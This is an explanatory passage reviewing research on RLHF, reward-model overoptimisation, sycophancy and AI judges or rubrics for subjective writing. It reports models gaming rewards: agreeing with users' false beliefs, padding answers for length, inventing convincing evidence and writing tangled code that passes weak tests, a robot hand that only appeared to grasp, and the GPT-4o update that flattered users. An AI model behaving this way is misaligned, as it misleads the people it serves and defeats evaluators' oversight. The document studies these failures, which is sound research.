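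Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used the features to predict people's choices. The model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

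The researchers then wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. They compared corrections with persuasive answers that agreed with the user. Each persuasive answer was the one a reward model rated highest out of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 rated the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the user's mistake above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it did the reverse 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

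Newer evidence suggests that people's general preference for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often appropriate, since users can be right. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers in three datasets were, on a seven-level scale:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
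|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was still more often the more agreeable one in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, and in HH-RLHF, by 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, it was more often the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points.

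In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because judges favour answers that share their misconceptions. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since its voters judge answers to their own questions. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so comparing them can't confirm it.

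Sycophancy in current models can come from the prompt as well as from preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, without further training.

### How a weak preference grows

Suppose that the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, that answers that agree win 60% of their comparisons with answers that correct the belief, and that each kind of answer has a single score. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4. If β is 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.5, and the trained model agrees 27% of the time. If β is 0.1, training multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the trained model agrees 94% of the time. With β at 0.1, training would raise even a starting rate of one in a thousand to about 5%.

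Real agreeing answers vary in score, and so do real corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement on a prompt increases exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. If β is large, this is nearly always the same as comparing average rewards. If β is small, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

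Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They used prompts in which the user states a wrong belief about a question with a known answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and made the answers more truthful on the rest.

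### Training too hard against a reward model

In these examples, the reward model predicts the judges' preferences accurately. In practice, it also makes prediction errors, and training that exploits them leads to overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying people for millions of judgements. They replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of this reference model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the reference model, treating that score as the true reward.

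They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest, which is known as best-of-n. The distance is then given by d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true reward closely follows

true reward = d × (gain − loss × d)

where gain and loss are constants that depend on the proxy. Suppose that gain is 1 and loss is 0.25. The true reward rises until d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and reaches 1. By the best of 60,000, it has fallen to 0.66, although every increase in n raises the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

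Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve:

true reward = d × (gain − loss × ln d)

Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the true reward was the same as without the penalty, so stopping training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

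Random error in the proxy can explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy's score. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance, each extra point on the proxy brings only half a point of true reward on average. But this kind of noise never makes the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the proxy's rules of thumb stop working.

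Their example of such a rule is length. Suppose the longer answer is always better in the comparisons because the short ones leave things out. The proxy learns that longer is better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any the judges saw, even though the extra words add nothing. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. If judges mistake length for care, the proxy learns the same rule from their choices, and new comparisons from the same judges will repeat the mistake.

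Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed how often the model won at a given distance, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A length correction can also penalise useful content, such as a necessary warning in an answer about a blood thinner.

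The basic pattern still appears with larger reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reference model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its new formula accounts for how much preference data the proxy had and fits the results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%.

### Does collecting fresh comparisons help?

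Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. If k rounds of comparisons and training together cover the same distance d as a single run would have, and the constants stay the same, the true reward increases by

loss × d × ln k

A second round adds 0.69 × loss × d, but a fourth adds only 0.29 × loss × d.

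Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts each time. Overoptimisation decreased, and the true reward improved most when they kept the comparisons from every round instead of only the latest. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, as the estimate suggests, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a large model.

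A reward model supplied the true reward in the experiments by Gao and by Wolf, so neither set of experiments could show what happens when the judges are wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Asking the same people to compare new videos from the same angle wouldn't correct this, just as new comparisons of the two proofs would produce the same 70%.

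### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. On a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to judge each answer. On a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write tests and run the code. They received bonuses for being right and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

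Only one of the three rewards came from pairwise comparisons. A second came from people's judgements of arguments about the reading passages, and the third, for programming, came from the two easiest tests for each problem. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward used in training | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
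|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena comparisons (reading) | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgements of arguments (reading) | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two easiest tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate after training. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on answers from before training. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people much less often.

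Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in this training. The reward models for the reading task never received the passages, so they couldn't judge whether an answer was right. The model being trained received passages cut so short that about 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer. In their reproduction, it learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time. On the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

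Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena comparisons, this time with a newer model, the full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward increased. Missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but it may not fully explain why the original model got worse. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain on the other two rewards.

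The original study therefore doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people, and its effect sizes are probably too high. But its evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The faulty setup also resembles some hard-to-check tasks, such as scoring the diet argument without access to the underlying studies.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar effect with absolute ratings. RLHF raised the share of answers given the top rating of 5 to more than 80%, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On one benchmark, the trained model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and misleading but technically true statements. Switching from comparisons to ratings therefore doesn't remove the incentive to please the evaluator.

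### The GPT-4o update

This incentive affected a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

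The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Several changes went out together, so we can't tell how much this reward contributed.

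A thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing two, so the episode isn't evidence against comparisons in particular. But comparisons may not have caught the problem either. When OpenAI tests a model with a small group of users, it normally collects side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs ratings and usage data, and it reports that these tests looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it launched the update because users seemed to like it.

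If a user wants a warmer tone in a eulogy, the model should provide it. If she says she has stopped taking her blood thinner because she feels well, warm approval could put her in danger, yet she might press thumbs-up for either response.

### Better-informed judges

Expert judges are the obvious remedy when ordinary judges miss errors. Suppose experts choose the correct proof 90% of the time, compared with 30% for everyone else. If experts make a share s of the comparisons, the correct proof wins when

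0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) > 0.5

so experts have to supply more than a third of the comparisons. With fewer, the wrong proof still gets the higher score. Sharma and colleagues recommend going beyond unaided, non-expert judgements, but they didn't train a reward model on experts' choices, so their study doesn't measure how much experts would help.

To measure what a perfect judge could achieve, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each prompt and had different judges pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An idealised judge that always preferred the truth still picked one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the answers generated for some prompts were truthful. Sycophancy also fell when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that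 the reward model scored, but by much less than with the idealised judge.

A developer can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose

corrected reward = r − λ × A

for prompts in which the user has a false belief, where A is 1 if the answer agrees with it and 0 otherwise. They prove that the right value of λ stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. An earlier study that they cite reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty, but they haven't tested their own version in training. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to fool. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false. That is possible for common misconceptions, but not for a user's opinion about a diet whose effects nobody has established.

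## Can AI judges and rubrics supply the reward for subjective work?

A reward model fitted to comparisons returns a score without reasons. If it gives a eulogy 1.8, the developer can't tell whether the score reflects the eulogy's memories or its length. An AI judge is a language model that a developer asks to score or compare outputs, and it can follow written instructions about what to reward. Researchers have built rewards on AI judges in two main ways. The judge either marks each output against a list of criteria or, during training, compares outputs with each other.

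### Marking against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for marking an output. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to supply the reward for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

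One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours of treatment for severe acid build-up in his blood. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. Both the formula and the dose of 150 are essential criteria in the rubric, so an answer that stops at 780 fails one of them even though its arithmetic is right.

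The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program computes

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They worded the pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. If the only criterion is that the final answer equals a known one, this method gives the same reward as a verifier. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single overall score from 1 to 10.

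Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with 7 billion parameters using GRPO, with sixteen answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The version published at ICLR 2026 reports gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative improvements over training with a judge that scored answers directly from 1 to 10 without a rubric, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

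The overall-score version produced these gains, and it did better than scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores. The HealthBench result may overstate the method's benefit, since GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers, and a policy can learn habits that one judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond avoids most of this problem because it has an answer key, and the gain there was much smaller.

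Another experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policies were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had when scoring | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
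| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, a rubric alone raised it by 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12.0. So a judge that already has a good answer gains about four points from the rubric, which is useful but far short of 31%.

The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. In a related test, rubrics with all four kinds of criteria led to a score of 37.2%, compared with 38.8% for the same rubrics without the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, also worked worse than a rubric written for the prompt.

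Rubrics can also help when a verifier exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that checking only the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it, and describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematics. It also describes a project that got better results by combining verifiers for closed questions with rubrics for open ones than by using either alone.

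### A rubric for a eulogy

Medicine and science have reference answers that an expert can defend. A eulogy doesn't, but a developer can still write a rubric for one. This one uses the same labels and weights:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her name and the number of her children correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Says that she taught the piano | Important | 0.7 |
| Tells at least one specific memory | Important | 0.7 |
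| Avoids grand praise, since she disliked fuss | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Thanks people for coming | Optional | 0.3 |

Suppose one eulogy consists of five flat sentences, each meeting one of the five criteria. It scores 3.6/3.6 = 1. Another centers on the way she called out wrong notes to her pupils from the kitchen, and the whole family laughs and then cries, but it never thanks anyone for coming. It scores 3.3/3.6, or about 0.92. If these were the only two answers in the group, GRPO would give the flat eulogy an advantage of +1 and the other −1, because it divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages this large even when the gap in scores is small.

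The rubric checks whether the eulogy includes a memory, but not how well the memory is told or whether the parts of the eulogy belong together. If the developer added "is moving" as a sixth criterion, the judge would have to make an absolute judgement of quality by answering only yes or no, which is a cruder version of the scoring that the rubric was supposed to replace.

Adding up the weights also allows trade-offs that no family would accept. A eulogy that gets the name wrong but meets every other criterion scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72, while one that only gets the name right and avoids grand praise scores 0.53. Gating the reward on the name, as with the dose of the blood thinner, would fix this case.

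Whoever writes the rubric has to take a side in the two daughters' disagreement. One daughter would give points for mentioning the runaway dog, and the other would list it as a pitfall. But a rubric makes this choice visible, and a developer can edit a line without collecting new comparisons.

Even with a good rubric, a policy stops learning from a prompt once all the eulogies it writes for that prompt meet all five criteria, because they all get a reward of 1. If the judge compares the eulogies with each other instead, it can still prefer some to others.

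### How wins become rewards

Suppose the policy writes four eulogies, A, B, C and D, for the same prompt. The judge compares all six pairs, and each eulogy's reward is the share of its three comparisons that it wins. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for a single criterion. Its version of GRPO subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

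| Eulogy | Beats | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1 | +0.50 |
| B | C, D | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| C | D | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D | none | 0 | −0.50 |

This method doesn't need consistent verdicts. If A beat B, B beat C, C beat A and all three beat D, then A, B and C would each get 0.67 for winning two of their three comparisons. It also doesn't need a Bradley–Terry model, because the policy trains directly on the wins.

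If every comparison has a winner, the average reward is always 0.5, so the reward can't reach a ceiling as the policy improves, and the developer can't tell from the average whether the eulogies are getting better.

Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight eulogies and 120 for sixteen. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by picking one answer at random from each group and comparing the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it beats this reference and −1 if it doesn't. If B is the reference, A gets +1, while C and D both get −1, although C is better than D. If D is the reference, A, B and C all get +1. Single rewards are therefore coarse, but better answers win more often over many draws. The program discards a prompt when more than about 80% of the verdicts go the same way, since the reference was then probably unusually good or bad.

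### A less accurate judge that trained a better writer

The judge in Writing-Zero is a trained model. It writes principles that suit the two texts, criticises both and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Training uses only which score is higher. Jia and colleagues started from about 200,000 human comparisons, of which 30,000 concerned writing, and kept about 10,000 of the clearest writing pairs. They first taught the judge with 1,000 sample critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only pairs on which Claude agreed with people whichever text came first. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for giving the higher score to the text that people preferred.

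The comparing judge agreed with people on only 57.5% of 1,036 pairs of Chinese cultural and creative writing, while an ordinary reward model trained on the full set of comparisons agreed on 64.7%. But the comparing judge worked better as a reward when the team trained a 32-billion-parameter model. The model's score on the team's own writing test rose from 1.23 to 3.84 with the comparing judge and to 2.83 with the ordinary reward model.

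With the ordinary reward model, the policy learned to append explanations of how well its text met the request. These took up about 22% of an average response, compared with about 4% for Writing-Zero. The policy also drifted into gibberish but scored higher than Writing-Zero on WritingBench, a public benchmark, which suggests that the benchmark doesn't reliably measure writing quality.

These results don't show that comparing caused the improvement, because the two runs also used different training algorithms, and the comparing judge wrote a critique while the ordinary reward model only returned a number. The team's writing test also relied on another reward model, though they say its scores matched human judgements well.

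When the team started from a model that could already write well, people saw much less difference. They preferred the version trained with comparisons in 28 of 166 cases and the version trained with the ordinary reward model in 18, and rated the two the same in 120. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 46 cases where people had a preference would happen about 18% of the time.

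### Criteria that depend on the pair

A rubric written in advance can't cover every difference between two eulogies. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge first lists the main differences between two answers, then writes weighted criteria for that pair. It scores the pair from −2 to +2 on each criterion, and a program takes the weighted average.

Suppose eulogy A is more restrained and has more memories, while B offers the mourners more comfort. The judge could give restraint a weight of 3 and a verdict of +1, memories a weight of 2 and a verdict of +2, and comfort a weight of 1 and a verdict of −1. The weighted average is (3 + 4 − 1) / 6 = +1, in favour of A. Checks by a program, such as a word limit, add to or subtract from this reward.

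The judge follows a written guideline, which the team calls a meta-rubric, on how to choose criteria and which failures are unacceptable. The team improved an expert's first draft by automatic search. A language model generated 32 edited versions at a time, the judge used each version on about 2,000 pairs that people had already compared, and the search kept the four versions that led the judge to agree with people most often. The finished guideline raised accuracy on RewardBench v2 from 85.4% to 90.7% without any change to the judge's parameters.

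Jia and colleagues then trained the same policy with different rewards. It averaged 71.3 on five public benchmarks with the Open Rubric System and 68.4 with an ordinary reward model. The largest gain was on JudgeMark-v2, but the policy trained with the ordinary reward model scored slightly higher on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence (82.2 against 81.2). So we can infer little from the average about how good the policy's eulogies would be.

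### Changing the criteria during training

Fixed rubrics have another weakness. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion for story writing, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Their full method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

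The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the method needs no stronger model. The method assumes that judging stories is easier than writing them. In a preliminary test, the model wrote several stories for each prompt and picked one by comparing them. GPT-5.2 preferred the picked stories to single attempts more than half the time.

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model won 73.9% of comparisons with its starting version on FictionBench, a set of story prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge. A model trained on overall rubric scores, following Gunjal and colleagues, won 57.5%. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the new model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the stories improved, because the annotators' test didn't use the judge that supplied the reward. But the annotators didn't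 read stories from the model trained on scores, so their preferences don't show that training on comparisons worked better than training on scores.

### Are AI judges better at comparing?

People sometimes compare outputs more reliably than they score them, though the difference depends on the task. An AI judge may not have the same strengths. It doesn't get tired, and a developer can have the same model score every output, which removes differences in severity between raters. Those differences are the main reason to prefer comparisons with a large group of human raters, so the case for comparisons is weaker with an AI judge.

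In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features mislead an AI judge when it scores each answer alone (pointwise) or compares two (pairwise). They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots. Then they had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and asked the judge again. The verdict switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time with pairwise judging, but only about 9% of the time with pointwise judging. All four judges, from the Llama and Qwen families, showed a similar gap.

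A second test used pairs of answers that followed the same three formatting instructions equally well, which a program could confirm. The judges had to consider only the formatting. They gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie only 2–7% of the time when comparing them, although the instructions allowed ties.

This would matter a lot in training. Suppose four eulogies are equally good, but one sounds more confident than the others. A judge that scores them separately might give all four an 8, and GRPO would get no training signal. A judge that compares them might choose the confident one all three times, giving that eulogy an advantage of +0.5. Training would then make the next eulogies sound a little more confident, and the judge's bias would again favor the most confident of them.

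But a judge can resist irrelevant features and still be inaccurate. One that gave every answer a 7 would never change its verdict, but it would be useless. The MT-Bench test measured only whether verdicts changed, not whether they were right, and some of the rewritten answers may have been better. The formatting test is stronger because the answers were known to be equal, but it doesn't show how well separate scores detect small differences that matter.

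*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tests how consistently AI judges rate the same pair of answers. On each of 29 tasks, two small OpenAI models each compared the same two answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can produce a winner even when the scores give little evidence of a difference.

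The tasks varied widely around the average. For 28% of them, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the most common one, and in the worst case 56% did (possible because ties were a third option). But one judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight of the tasks, and the other did so on ten. The answers averaged about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for their scores to differ, so in some cases the comparisons may have reflected a real difference that the scores didn't show. Yagubyan also deliberately chose closely matched answers, so verdicts on ordinary pairs should be more stable.

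Repeating a comparison reduces this instability. In Yagubyan's data, a judge needed an average of 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. Collecting 11 votes on every pair among eight eulogies would take 308 comparisons for one prompt. Training may need fewer repeats because a win rate already averages several verdicts. Repeating comparisons would not remove a judge's preference for confident eulogies.

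### Evidence in favour of comparing

The training experiments mostly favour comparisons. When Motwani and colleagues replaced the comparisons in their method with absolute scores, its win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. When they trained with a fixed rubric, the win rate was 69.6% with comparisons and 57.5% with scores. Each test used the same judge and starting model for both reward formats, so these results are better evidence than those from Writing-Zero, where several things changed at once.

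FictionBench also compares stories in pairs, which may favour a model trained on comparisons. Training on comparisons had a smaller advantage on a benchmark that scores stories against 18 criteria, with scores of 80.9 against 79.6 with the full method and 82.0 against 80.3 with a fixed rubric. On a third benchmark, whether training appeared to help depended on the format: Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the full method to the starting model in 59.2% of comparisons, but gave it a slightly lower rubric score (40.0 against 40.8).

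Comparisons helped much less with health questions. The full method improved the HealthBench score by 14.6%, and the version with absolute scores improved it by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score a health answer alone because its criteria, such as whether it lists a treatment's side effects, are close to matters of fact. They argue that the clarity of a story's plot is a matter of degree, so it helps the judge to have a second story to compare it with. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two kinds of task.

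The Open Rubric System also worked better when it compared answers than when it scored them separately. Its accuracy as a judge averaged 89.4% over four benchmarks with comparison and 86.1% with separate scoring. Training with its rewards led to average scores of 71.3 and 69.4, respectively, and more than half of that 1.9-point difference came from JudgeMark-v2.

Seeing a second eulogy probably helps mainly because it helps the judge work out what to look for, much as people notice how few memories one eulogy has after reading another with more. When the judge wrote its criteria from the prompt alone, before it saw the two answers, its accuracy on RewardBench v2 was 86.2%, almost the same as the 86.1% for separate scoring. When it based its criteria on the differences between the answers, its accuracy was 90.7%.

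These results can be reconciled with those of Tripathi and colleagues. If one answer is better, seeing both helps a judge find out why. If the answers are equally good, the judge still looks for a difference, and an irrelevant one may decide the result. Training involves both cases, but the second becomes more common if the policy's answers grow more alike.

In the Writing-Zero project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. The Open Rubric System takes an easy precaution that removes most of the effect of position. It judges each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. This can't catch any preference for an assertive tone, because the tone stays with the eulogy when the order changes. A developer would have to test for that separately, for example by rewriting some eulogies in a more assertive tone and checking whether they start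 to win.

### Can AI judges recognise good writing?

All of this assumes that the judge has some idea of what people like. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The texts cover 51 categories, from science fiction to eulogies. Twenty language models wrote them, and the team removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors so that a judge couldn't choose the better text just by spotting mistakes.

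The four ordinary reward models in the test chose the text that people preferred 52.7% of the time on average, and fourteen AI judges did so 53.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The paper reports 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

The first two figures are averages, but 81.8% is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in one language. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Averaging all three models over both languages, as the paper does for the ordinary reward models, gives about 64.6%. This is still clearly better than 52.7%, but well below 81.8%.

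Reasoning alone doesn't explain the best result either, since another reasoning reward model of the same size got 56.8% in English. Among the general AI judges, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, got 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't, got 68.7%. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy. Much of the best model's lead must come from something else, perhaps its training data.

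The results also call for caution because two different reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres. This looks like a copying error and could have shifted the 52.7% slightly. The reported scores also vary widely between genres, with one reward model getting only 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, so they are probably based on about eleven pairs of poems.

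Length may still have helped some judges pick the preferred text. In the full English set, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and describes them as matched for length.

The human preferences came from absolute scores. Eleven trained experts rated texts from 0 to 3 without comparing them directly. The team then paired texts whose scores differed by at least a point, if two of three raters agreed on which was better. The benchmark therefore tests whether a judge can predict a difference in experts' scores, which may differ from the choice a reader would make when comparing both texts. Where the third rater disagreed, even a judge that matched every preference label would contradict one of the three raters.

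Despite these flaws, the main finding looks sound, because Writing-Zero found something similar with different data. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.3% on RewardBench, which includes many answers with plain errors, but only 56.4% on Writing-Zero's pairs of creative writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.0% on the same pairs. A high score on a general benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a judge can pick the better of two pieces of creative writing.

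A judge with 57.5% accuracy can still be useful, as Writing-Zero suggests, provided its mistakes are mostly random. Benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether the mistakes are random or share a cause, such as a bias toward confident prose. Models newer than those tested may well be more accurate, but their mistakes could still share a cause.

### What the methods still take from people

None of these systems has escaped human preferences, although some need far fewer new comparisons than ordinary RLHF.

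| System | Judge during training | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini, unchanged | Some of the reference answers, and the weights |
| Writing-Zero (Jia and colleagues) | A model trained to compare texts | About 200,000 comparisons, later filtered |
| Open Rubric System (Jia and colleagues) | Qwen3-235B, unchanged | A first guideline, about 2,000 comparisons, and further examples and reviews for particular fields |
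| Rubric Curriculum RL (Motwani and colleagues) | A frozen copy of the starting model | A list of criteria |

The method in the last row still depends indirectly on human judgement, although Motwani and colleagues describe it as needing no human annotations. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, and its taste in stories came from that earlier training. Judges used without further training, such as GPT-4o-mini, also have preferences from their earlier training. A developer who uses one adopts the tastes of people who knew nothing about this grandmother, and any biases the judge's training added.

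A written guideline makes those tastes easier to replace. One daughter could ask for the dog story and her sister could rule it out, and the same judge could apply either instruction without new training. The two instructions would produce different rewards for the same eulogy, and the family would still have to choose between them.
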